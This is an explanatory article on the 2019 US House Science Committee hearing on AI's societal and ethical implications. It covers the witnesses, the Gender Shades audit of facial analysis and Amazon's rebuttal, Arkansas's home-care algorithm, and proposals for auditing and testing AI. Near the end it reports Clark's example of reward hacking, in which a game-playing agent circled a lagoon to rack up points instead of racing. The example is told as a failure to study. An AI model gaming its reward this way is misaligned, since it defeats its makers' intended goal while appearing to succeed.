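# The 2019 House Science Committee hearing on the societal and ethical implications of artificial intelligence

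## The hearing, the committee and the four witnesses

The US House of Representatives Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a public hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications" in Washington on 26 June 2019. The committee asked four witnesses what harm artificial intelligence (AI) was doing and what Congress should do about it. The witnesses were Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University; Jack Clark of OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco; Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns and does research on biased software; and Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in Tennessee.

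The hearing took place more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and the software discussed mostly did a single job, such as ranking job applicants, matching faces or reading medical reports. Most of it used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. One of Clark's examples was a system that sorts fruit into safe and rotten, which is trained on many labelled pictures and then labels new ones.

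### What the committee could do

Congressional committees hold hearings to collect evidence in public. Members question witnesses, and the committee publishes the exchange along with the witnesses' written submissions. A committee can subpoena witnesses, but these four came by invitation. Members don't vote on proposals at a hearing, and the witnesses' advice isn't binding. To become law, a bill has to go through a separate drafting session, called a markup, then pass the House and the Senate and normally be signed by the president.

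Hearings also let a committee supervise the agencies it oversees. In May 2019, one of the Science Committee's subcommittees questioned the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) about the agency's budget, according to the charter printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Review of the National Science Foundation FY 2020 Budget Request* (2019). NSF funds research, much of it at universities. The committee also oversees research at the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and mostly voluntary technical standards.

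The House divides subjects among its committees, and the Science Committee had much more say over research than over the conduct of private companies. Consumer protection and civil rights law belong mainly to other committees, including Energy and Commerce and Judiciary. The bills that members brought up on 26 June reflected the committee's focus on research. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced one to expand AI research, and Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, was co-sponsoring another to use the Energy Department's computers on veterans' health data. A request that NIST test AI systems fitted easily into this work, but a legal duty on companies to open their systems to inspection, however persuasive the case for it, did not.

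Other committees were examining parts of the subject at about the same time. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on facial recognition and civil rights on 22 May, for which it received an earlier *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). In June the House Intelligence Committee examined faked audio and video and received the *Written testimony of Jack Clark* (2019). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on persuasive technology on internet platforms on 25 June, with a different representative from AI Now (*Written Testimony of Rashida Richardson*, 2019). On 26 June, the same day as the Science Committee hearing, a task force of the House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on AI in finance, for which the Brookings Institution scholar Nicol Turner Lee prepared the *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2019).

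### The policy background

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and in the week before the hearing a committee of administration officials published an updated plan for federally funded AI research. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Science Committee's senior Republican, summarised both in a statement printed in the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The administration's initiative required NIST to draw up a federal plan for technical standards that would support reliable and trustworthy AI. The research priorities Lucas listed included the safety of AI systems, their evaluation through standards and benchmarks, and their ethical, legal and societal implications.

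The committee had held two hearings on AI in the previous Congress, when Republicans controlled the House. The first took place exactly a year earlier, on 26 June 2018. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018), a staff memorandum for members, describes the hearing's purpose as understanding the state of the technology and the difference between narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and general AI, which would act intelligently across many. OpenAI sent a witness to that hearing too, its co-founder Greg Brockman. The second hearing, on 12 July 2018, covered machine learning at the Energy Department, in universities and in industry. The witnesses listed in the committee's *Big Data Challenges and Advanced Computing Solutions* (2018) were researchers from two national laboratories, General Electric and Carnegie Mellon University.

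Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had sat through several years of such discussions, said in 2019 that the committee had landed only "glancing blows" on ethics while it talked about mathematics and promise. That fairly describes the emphasis, though ethics had come up. *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018), the transcript of the first hearing, records Lipinski's warning that biased data would produce biased results "from seemingly objective machines". The 2019 hearing differed in that it focused mainly on social effects and was held before the full committee instead of two subcommittees.

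### Two opening statements

Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, had become chairwoman when her party won the House. She opened with examples of discrimination: software that showed job advertisements differently to men and women, racial bias in crime-forecasting systems, and companies that used AI to choose which ZIP codes would get an offer. "We know that these risks exist," she said, and added that nobody yet fully understood how to reduce them. She called the executive order and the research plan important steps, but complained that they treated ethics "as an add-on rather than an integral component" of AI research, where they mentioned it at all.

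The research plan did cover ethics. Lipinski had pointed out in 2018 that the original 2016 plan included ethical, legal and societal implications among its seven priorities, and Lucas found the same item in the update. Johnson objected to putting ethics under a separate heading. A plan can list ethics as a field of study without changing how engineers in other fields work. She wanted ethical questions considered from the earliest stages of research and education through design and use.

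Baird spoke for the Republicans in Lucas's place. He put more emphasis on American leadership and warned that countries "who don't share our values" might otherwise set AI standards. He also acknowledged that AI could reinforce social and economic imbalances, and said that a thorough examination of bias, ethics and reliability was critical to keeping the lead. He promised that the committee would work over the next few months on bipartisan legislation to support a national AI strategy. That work led to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

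The parties were therefore closer than the word "add-on" suggests. Johnson also appealed to leadership, arguing that a country that neglected ethics would lose its chance to shape international norms. The parties differed more clearly over money and the administration's record. Anderson (2019), in *House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI*, an account for the Computing Research Association, reports that Baird repeated Johnson's call for more investment, but Baird's statement contains no such call. He welcomed the administration's priorities and asked for cooperation between industry, universities and federal agencies, while Johnson said that leadership required a willingness to invest.

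### The witnesses

Meredith Whittaker had founded AI Now with the researcher Kate Crawford in 2016 to study the social effects of AI. Johnson introduced her as a research scientist at New York University with over a decade of experience in industry, but did not name Google, where Whittaker still worked when she testified. Whittaker had helped to organise the Google walkout of November 2018, a protest over the company's handling of sexual harassment in which, by the organisers' count, 20,000 employees and contractors took part. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, Whittaker (2019) said that she had "proudly organized with fellow tech workers at Google and beyond". She was therefore criticising large technology companies while employed by one and already in open conflict with it. She left Google in July 2019, a few weeks after the hearing. AI Now's recent work included a 2018 framework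 for algorithmic impact assessments, which are reviews of a system's likely effects, with public input, before anyone buys or uses it. In April 2019 it had also published a study of diversity in the AI industry. On the same subject, Whittaker told the committee that women made up 10 per cent of research staff at Google and 15 per cent at Facebook.

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director. He also helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI, and held a research fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In a footnote to *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) explained that he could be blunt because OpenAI "does not deploy commercial products into the world" and so had no business that regulation might hurt. This remained true until June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to its models.

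Much of Clark's tracking depended on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of data with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Clark's example was ImageNet, a collection of photographs. A system proposes five labels for each picture and scores a point if one of them is right. The success rate rose from about 72 per cent in 2010 to above 97 per cent in 2017. Clark argued that gains of this kind had made AI "good enough" to sell, and that people ought to ask for whom it was good enough. They cannot tell from an average score, because it doesn't show whose pictures, or whose faces, account for the remaining errors.

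Joy Buolamwini, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, studied algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how well or how fairly an automated system treats different groups of people. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League after facial analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She was best known for auditing facial analysis products from companies including IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. In such an audit, people outside the company that built an AI system test it and publish their methods and results, which can reveal bias.

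*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019), given to the Science Committee, distinguishes two ways in which such bias does damage. Sometimes a system makes more mistakes about one group. For example, researchers who compared 24 leading pedestrian-detection methods found that they missed children more often than adults, which is alarming in a technology meant for self-driving cars. In other cases, people have to spend extra time and effort to get a system to accept them, which Buolamwini calls the "exclusion overhead". One transgender Uber driver had to go through more than 100 photo identity checks in 18 months and then lost her account.

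Either kind of bias can arise unintentionally. Amazon trained an internal hiring tool on ten years of its own hiring data, and the tool learned from those decisions to rank applicants lower if their résumés contained the word "women's". Deleting the word would not necessarily fix such a tool, because other details in a résumé can also indicate a person's sex.

Georgia Tourassi directed the Health Data Sciences Institute at Oak Ridge, a laboratory that a contractor manages for the Energy Department. She had trained as a physicist and biomedical engineer and spent 18 years at Duke University Medical Center before moving to Oak Ridge in 2011. Tourassi (2019), in *Statement of Georgia Tourassi*, described software that extracts information from pathology reports for 12 cancer registries, work that registry staff otherwise do by hand. She also described a joint project with the Department of Veterans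 Affairs on prostate cancer, heart disease and suicide. She was more hopeful about AI than the other three witnesses, but in three decades in the field she had seen earlier enthusiasm fade, and she warned the committee against "unrealistic expectations of universal benefits". Baird and Lucas each mentioned her, and no other witness, in their statements. Her laboratory was the only one of the witnesses' four organisations that belonged to an agency the committee oversaw.

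Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, remarked that a panel with three women on it did not resemble the technology industry, which she thought was about 20 per cent female. Nobody on the panel spoke for Amazon, Microsoft, IBM or any other company whose products the witnesses criticised, and this bears more on the evidence than the panel's gender balance does. OpenAI was represented but had nothing on the market. The committee heard the companies' side of the argument only when a member raised it.

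### Two hours and 24 recommendations

The hearing ran from 10 a.m. to 12:03 p.m. Each witness had five minutes to speak, and then each member had five minutes for both questions and answers. Sixteen members took a turn, eleven Democrats and five Republicans. When a member put one question to the whole panel, each witness had about a minute to answer. Baird spent his entire turn on Tourassi and said he wished he had time for the others. Because time was short, most of the supporting detail is in the written statements. The record stayed open for two weeks so that members could send further questions.

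Beyer thanked the panel for its "concrete recommendations", which he said the committee did not often get. He said he had counted 24, ranging from making companies waive trade secrecy to a tax on AI. He did not list them, and another reader could easily count differently, because Whittaker numbered her proposals from one to four while Clark spread his across separate passages on government, universities and industry. Beyer hoped the committee would follow up on many of them, or at least on "the ones that are congressionally appropriate".

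## An outside audit of facial analysis and Amazon's response

Buolamwini's evidence came from two tests of software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Technology companies sold this as one function of a facial analysis service. A customer's program sent a picture over the internet, and the service returned a label, "male" or "female", often with other details such as whether the person was smiling. Anyone could become a customer, so researchers could test the service without asking the company, though they could not see the pictures used to train it.

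### How the audit worked

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked the makeup of two existing benchmarks. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection, and 7.4 per cent of those in Adience, a set made for testing guesses of age and gender. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the populations of the African and Nordic countries lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the people in the new set.

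Three people, including the two authors, then labelled each portrait by gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The authors preferred skin type to race because people of one race vary widely in skin colour and racial categories differ between countries. They judged gender from names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the products did.

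In April and May 2017 they submitted the portraits to services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, and compared the answers with the labels. The services made these shares of errors:

| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
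| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A good average can hide a result like those in the third column. Suppose a program is tested on 900 lighter-skinned men and 100 darker-skinned women, and gets 1 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women wrong. It makes 9 + 30 = 39 mistakes in 1,000, so its maker can truthfully advertise 96 per cent accuracy. Microsoft's overall error was 6.3 per cent. With its error rate for each group unchanged, it would have had an overall error of about 2.2 per cent on a test with the same mix of people as IJB-A, where 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men.

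Microsoft's error rate was 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 10.7 per cent for all women and 12.9 per cent for all darker-skinned people. Splitting the results by only one trait at a time would have missed the higher rate. Measuring errors for combinations of traits is called intersectional analysis. Buolamwini took the idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed in 1989 that American courts had repeatedly rejected black women's discrimination claims unless the women could prove discrimination against all women or against all black people.

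Photo quality is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Gender Shades looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and included people of both skin groups. Darker-skinned women there still had error rates between 23.8 and 36.0 per cent, while no service exceeded 1.6 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The comparison is small, since only 91 of the 437 South Africans were lighter-skinned. The paper did not establish the cause of the gap. Skin colour itself might matter less than face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the companies' training pictures.

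Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, so the audit was not entirely external to Microsoft, which performed best of the three companies. But the paper describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

### The retest and the figures Congress heard

The companies received the findings in December 2017, about two months before publication. In August 2018 Deborah Raji, then an undergraduate, and Buolamwini retested the three services on the same portraits and added two more, from Amazon and a small company called Kairos. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found in *Actionable Auditing* that all three original companies had released new versions and that their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's error rate for this group was now about 1.5 per cent, while IBM's was still 17 per cent. Amazon's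 product, Rekognition, misclassified 31.4 per cent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that publicly naming companies had pushed them to improve. IBM and Microsoft supported this conclusion by referring to the first study when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether companies left out of the first audit had improved more slowly. A company could also tune its product to do well on this kind of portrait without fixing it for other pictures.

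The figures Buolamwini gave Congress mostly match the papers. According to the committee's transcript, she said Amazon's error rates were 0 per cent "for white men" and 31 per cent "for women of color". Those numbers are correct, but the study deliberately sorted people by skin type rather than race.

Her written statement to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology also cites error rates as high as 47 per cent in the 2018 study. This figure applies only to women with type VI skin, for whom two of the three services had error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 per cent, as reported in The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*. Random guessing would have an error rate of 50 per cent. For lighter-skinned men, the statement gives the error rate as "no more than 1%" in one place and "no more than .08%" in another. The paper's highest error rate for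 this group across the full set of portraits is 0.8 per cent, so the second figure appears to have a misplaced decimal point.

### Amazon's objections and the replies

Amazon responded in January 2019, the day after the retest became public. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), presented the company's case in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

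Wood's main complaint was that the researchers had tested the wrong function. Rekognition offered facial analysis, which describes a face, and facial recognition, which looks for other pictures of the same person. Wood wrote that the two used different technology and training data, and that customers used facial analysis mainly to search photo collections. Police used facial recognition, so in Wood's view errors in guessing gender did not measure how well Rekognition identified suspects.

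Wood also objected that the paper did not state a confidence threshold. Rekognition gave each answer a confidence score, and customers could ignore answers that scored below a threshold they chose. For police work, Amazon recommended a threshold of 99 per cent, with a person making the final decision. The researchers had also used a version that Amazon replaced in November 2018. Amazon had tested the new version on 12,000 pictures, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately it classified gender. When Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces, it found no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold. Wood added that Amazon could not reproduce the researchers' results, that they had not accepted its offers to work together, and that nobody had reported any police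 misuse of Rekognition in more than two years.

A dispute over IBM's error rates gives some support to the point about thresholds. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained that IBM had repeated the first study and found an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 16.97 per cent in the researchers' retest. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99 per cent, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Leaving out the doubtful cases lowers the error rate, but the customer then has no answer for those faces. In 2017 IBM's service had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would probably have excluded more of them than of any other group.

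Amazon's own tests are harder to assess because Wood gave no error rates for the 12,000 pictures and no results for women and men within each ethnic group. He also did not report how many genuine matches the system missed at the 99 per cent threshold. This matters because a strict enough threshold will remove false matches from almost any system, but will also make it miss real ones. His objection about the version was partly fair, since the audit covered Rekognition as it was in August 2018, but that was also the version customers were buying at the time.

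Buolamwini replied within days. She argued that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, whatever its purpose, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The same article quotes the sheriff's office in Washington County, an Amazon customer, which told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." This weakened Amazon's defence, because a recommended setting protects nobody if police don't use it. Buolamwini (2019), in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, also argued that police and governments could abuse these services "regardless of accuracy".

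At the hearing, she accused an Amazon vice president of making false statements about her work. In her written statement, she named Wood and Michael Punke, Amazon's head of global public policy. One example she gave was the claim that she had not published her method, which had been public since 2017. The complaint in Wood's post was narrower and concerned the missing threshold.

Other researchers followed with an open letter in the spring. Its first 26 signers included Yoshua Bengio, a recent Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. More than 70 people had signed by the time of the hearing. They defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, arguing that no law or required standard protected civil liberties from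 its use, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology* reports. They also warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. If officers have this tendency, a human check on each match is a weaker safeguard than Wood suggested.

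### What the audit can show about policing and hiring

Amazon was right that facial analysis and facial recognition are different functions. A police search compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and lists the faces that look most alike. It can produce a false match or miss the right person, and the rate of each error depends on the size of the database, the quality of the picture and the match threshold. The audit did not measure these errors, so it does not show that police searches misidentify 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. It did establish that large companies were selling facial analysis with a serious defect for darker-skinned women. In 2017 none of the three services gave customers accuracy figures on the standard tests of gender classification.

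Evidence about facial recognition had to come from direct tests of it, such as one the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran in 2018. Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems* recounts that Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots in that test. Amazon also objected to the ACLU's use of the default threshold of 80 per cent.

In December 2019, NIST published a much larger study of 189 algorithms from most of the industry, though not Amazon. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two pictures show the same person, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The rates were often highest for African American women. Errors can still be rare after a hundredfold increase, such as from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the differences were far smaller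 in some algorithms than in others. Still, NIST found a pattern in face recognition similar to the one Buolamwini and Gebru had found in software that guesses gender.

The problem persisted. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on software that British police used to search their national database. At one of the lower thresholds it tested, searches produced a false match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of black people. Among black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women. The British government said it had bought a replacement without significant bias.

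The audit is even weaker evidence about hiring. Whittaker and Buolamwini both mentioned HireVue, a company whose software scored video interviews partly on applicants' facial expressions. The audit gives employers good reason to ask whether such software reads darker-skinned women's faces accurately, but it did not test HireVue's product and doesn't show whether anyone missed out on a job. Even if the software read every face equally well, employers would still need separate evidence that facial expressions predict good work. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis.

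Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching for a year in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, and in May 2021 it extended the pause until further notice. In January 2024, after the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition, Amazon said it had not relaxed its policy, which covered only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations.

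### Changes to research practice

Buolamwini based her proposals on the weakness of existing benchmarks. In 2014 Facebook researchers reported an accuracy of 97.35 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the leading test of face recognition. By one estimate, 77.5 per cent of the people in it were men and 83.5 per cent were white. She asked Congress to require government-funded studies of AI that deals with people to report which groups they include and leave out. One of her examples was a Stanford system that matched dermatologists at recognising skin cancer but was tested overwhelmingly on pictures of lighter skin. Doctors reading such a report would have learned that the system's accuracy on dark skin was unknown.

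Buolamwini also wanted intersectional testing, where it applies, in government-funded research and in NIST's own evaluations, and regular intersectional audits of companies that sell AI to public agencies. She recommended datasheets and model cards, two documentation formats that researchers had recently proposed. A datasheet, which Whittaker also recommended, records where data came from and how it was collected and labelled. A model card describes how a finished system performs, including on different groups of people, and what it is unsuitable for. Buolamwini explained the need for such measures in her written statement with an example. One company's head of quality assurance had told her, with regret, that the company had not tested its product on darker-skinned faces because it could make a sale without the extra effort.

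AI companies now often publish model cards, though they largely decide what to put in them. Filling gaps in face datasets can also harm the people it is meant to help, and Buolamwini warned that companies might do it by gathering more faces without consent. The statistics on face datasets in her own statement came from an IBM project, Diversity in Faces, which had used photographs that people had posted on Flickr without knowing that IBM would use them.

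Buolamwini's concern about research money came from her dispute with Amazon. In 2019 NSF and Amazon began jointly funding research on fairness in AI. The law professor Yochai Benkler, whom she quoted, put the programme at $7.6 million, or 0.03 per cent of what Amazon spent on research and development in 2018. NSF chose the projects through its usual peer review and Amazon had no say, but Benkler argued that the company could still promote whichever results suited it. Buolamwini said she was now less inclined to seek NSF funding for such work. She gave no example of Amazon influencing a grant, but complained that the arrangement might discourage the company's critics from applying, which peer review cannot prevent.

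### A tax to pay for it

To replace company sponsorship, she proposed an "AI accountability tax" on companies that use AI on a significant part of the US population. The money would pay for independent research and help people whom AI had harmed. She calculated that 0.5 per cent of the annual revenue of six companies would raise $4.4 billion. The revenues that the companies reported for 2018 bear this out:

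| Company | 2018 revenue ($ billion) | Tax at 0.5% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 265.6 | 1,328 |
| Amazon | 232.9 | 1,164 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 136.8 | 684 |
| Microsoft | 110.4 | 552 |
| IBM | 79.6 | 398 |
| Facebook | 55.8 | 279 |
| **Total** | **881.1** | **4,405** |

NSF's budget for 2019 was about $8.1 billion, so this would have been a very large sum for one field. A tax on revenue also falls unevenly. Amazon would have paid nearly 12 per cent of its 2018 profit and Facebook little more than 1 per cent, although AI was at least as important to Facebook's business. Apple's bill would have depended mostly on phone sales. Buolamwini accepted the heavier burden on Amazon, which she named as one of the companies that avoided corporate income tax and should pay anyway.

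Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked how she had arrived at "5 percent". She corrected the rate to 0.5 percent and suggested adding the tax to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced that year. As she described it, the bill covered companies with more than $50 million in revenue that reached over a million consumers or their devices, so the tax might have applied to far more than six firms. She did not explain why she chose that rate, and nobody asked how a new fund could spend so much money well. Congress has not adopted the tax.

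### Legal protection for auditors

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986 to combat hacking, makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization" or to exceed one's authorized access. Many websites' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, and prosecutors had sometimes treated violations as crimes. Buolamwini and Gebru could test facial analysis as ordinary customers, but a researcher testing whether a job site treats men and women differently may have to invent applicants. Buolamwini asked Congress to make such research legal when it served the public interest.

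The courts did part of this. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, in March 2020, researchers who planned to test job sites with fictitious profiles asked a federal court in Washington whether they risked prosecution. The judge found that merely breaking a public website's terms of service was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States*, in June 2021, the Supreme Court considered the case of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money. It ruled that people do not exceed their access by misusing information they are entitled to see. The justices left open whether a written policy, rather than a technical barrier such as a password, can put information off limits. In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges over fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites that only breached the site's terms.

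Auditors face less legal risk than they did in 2019, but part of their protection depends on a policy that the Justice Department can withdraw, and Congress has not added an exemption for them to the Act. Companies can also still sue for breach of contract. In April 2022 an appeals court found that the data firm hiQ probably did not violate the Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but that November a lower court held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. None of these rulings requires a company to show an auditor its training data or contracts, which it can withhold as trade secrets.

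## Company ethics principles or binding rules

Whittaker's complaint about trade secrets was part of a wider argument that a few companies had too much control over AI to be restrained by their own promises. She thought Congress should impose binding rules, meaning legal duties that a public authority or a court can enforce.

In her written statement to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Whittaker pointed out that many of the techniques behind AI were decades old, but the amount of data and computing power had changed, and only a handful of companies had enough of both. Start-ups mostly rented their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The public therefore learned about AI largely from the companies selling it. Confidentiality hindered outsiders who wanted to check the claims, since a company could treat even the existence of a contract as secret.

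The people assessed by AI systems had the least say in their use. Tenants in Brooklyn found out that their landlord wanted face recognition at the entrance because their homes were rent-stabilised and the plan needed a state agency's approval. Without that requirement, tenants might have found out after their landlord had signed the contract. The Brooklyn landlord dropped the plan that November. Whittaker also described software that advised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) whether to detain or release immigrants. In 2017 ICE changed the software so that it could only recommend detention. Correcting it for bias would not have helped, because ICE had already decided what it should recommend.

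Whittaker welcomed companies' ethics principles as a start, but warned that they could delay regulation. A company could admit that problems existed and publish its good intentions without giving anyone outside the company the power to change its decisions. She cited an essay by the scholar Ben Wagner, but named no law that a company had prevented this way.

### Google's principles and the Dragonfly project

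Her main example was Google, her employer. In 2018 thousands of its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, Google chose not to renew the contract and drew up its AI Principles in response to the outcry. Google listed four kinds of technology it would not pursue: those likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would still go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

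Google published its AI principles in June 2018. In August the news site The Intercept revealed that the company was building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Human rights groups called Dragonfly a breach of the principles, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the plans were exploratory. Whittaker told Congress that Google had never explained how the project fitted its promises, and that protests seemed to have done more than the principles to stop the project. Three weeks after the hearing, a Google executive told a Senate subcommittee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

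Whether Dragonfly broke the promise depends on how "purpose" is interpreted. Google could have argued that a search engine exists to provide information, even if a government removes some of it. Critics could answer that this version existed to make censorship possible. Whittaker's point was that Google had given no outsider the authority to decide. The principles still had some use, because critics could cite them as a standard the company had set for itself.

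Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The new text mentions human oversight and due diligence "to align with" international law and human rights, among other things, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). Google needed nobody's permission for the change, which two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, defended by pointing to global competition over AI, in which they thought democracies should lead.

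A company's promises can have legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle an FTC charge that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. This power works well against a specific false statement about a product in use, but it is much less useful when a company openly withdraws a promise about what it will build.

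### The home-care algorithm in Arkansas

Whittaker's clearest case of harm came from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed. The state then began using an algorithm instead. An assessor asked a long list of questions, and software used about 60 of the answers to put the person in a category with a set number of hours. For some people, a one-point difference on one answer changed their help by dozens of hours a month. A woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. Plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. State officials replied that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that many people had gained hours.

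The errors emerged in a federal lawsuit that the charity Legal Aid of Arkansas filed in 2016. When the algorithm's designer rechecked one plaintiff's figures during the court hearing, the state had to admit that her hours were wrong. The company running the software had used a version that left out diabetes and had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which reduced care for hundreds of people, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). Whittaker said that the harm might have continued unchecked without the lawsuit. Appeal results support her claim, since only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won.

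The dispute continued after the lawsuits. In May 2018 a state court barred the method because the public notice had not properly explained the change, according to Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The trial judge held the department in contempt after it brought the method back under an emergency rule. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* reports that the state supreme court overturned the contempt order, though the chief justice thought the department had got round the earlier ruling. Arkansas changed systems in 2019. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer, told The Markup that the new system made about 30 per cent of existing beneficiaries ineligible. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a later suit over lost care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

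The case fits only part of Whittaker's argument. A non-profit group of health researchers had designed the algorithm, a kind of flowchart that fitted on about 20 printed pages. It did not involve big technology companies or their data. The state had failed to test what it bought. Experts at a workshop described in the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) said that testing the results at the start could have limited some of the harm in such cases.

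## Government testing of AI and the question of more powerful systems

Arkansas discovered the faults in its home-care algorithm only after disabled people had lost help. Jack Clark wanted the federal government to routinely test AI products for faults, both those on sale and those already in use. Georgia Tourassi proposed that national laboratories do similar work with data too sensitive to publish. Neither proposal would have given the testers power over companies.

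### Why "good enough" systems fail

Clark thought that AI had become good enough to sell before its makers had prepared it for everyone who would encounter it. Some image recognition systems labelled products from rich countries accurately but failed on products from poor ones. Speech recognition did very badly with heavy accents. People had chosen which pictures or voices to train each system on and what task to give it. Clark called these choices value judgements and said that the people making them came from similar backgrounds.

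In his written statement, Clark distinguished process failures from failures of the learning algorithm. A process failure comes from the way an organisation builds and checks its product. For example, Google's photo service labelled a black man as a gorilla, probably because Google had too few suitable training pictures and had not tested for the mistake. When the algorithm fails, the system often achieves the goal it was given but not the one its makers intended. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points went with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored highly while its boat burned. Clark thought process failures did more damage in 2019 but algorithm failures might become serious in the long term.

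Clark also expected AI's weaknesses to grow as systems used more computing power. OpenAI had found that the computing used to train the largest systems had increased 300,000-fold in about six years. He wrote that the usual doubling of computer power every 18 months would have produced a 12-fold increase over the same period. A 12-fold increase would take nearly five and a half years, so a 300,000-fold increase in that time implies a doubling about every three and a half months.

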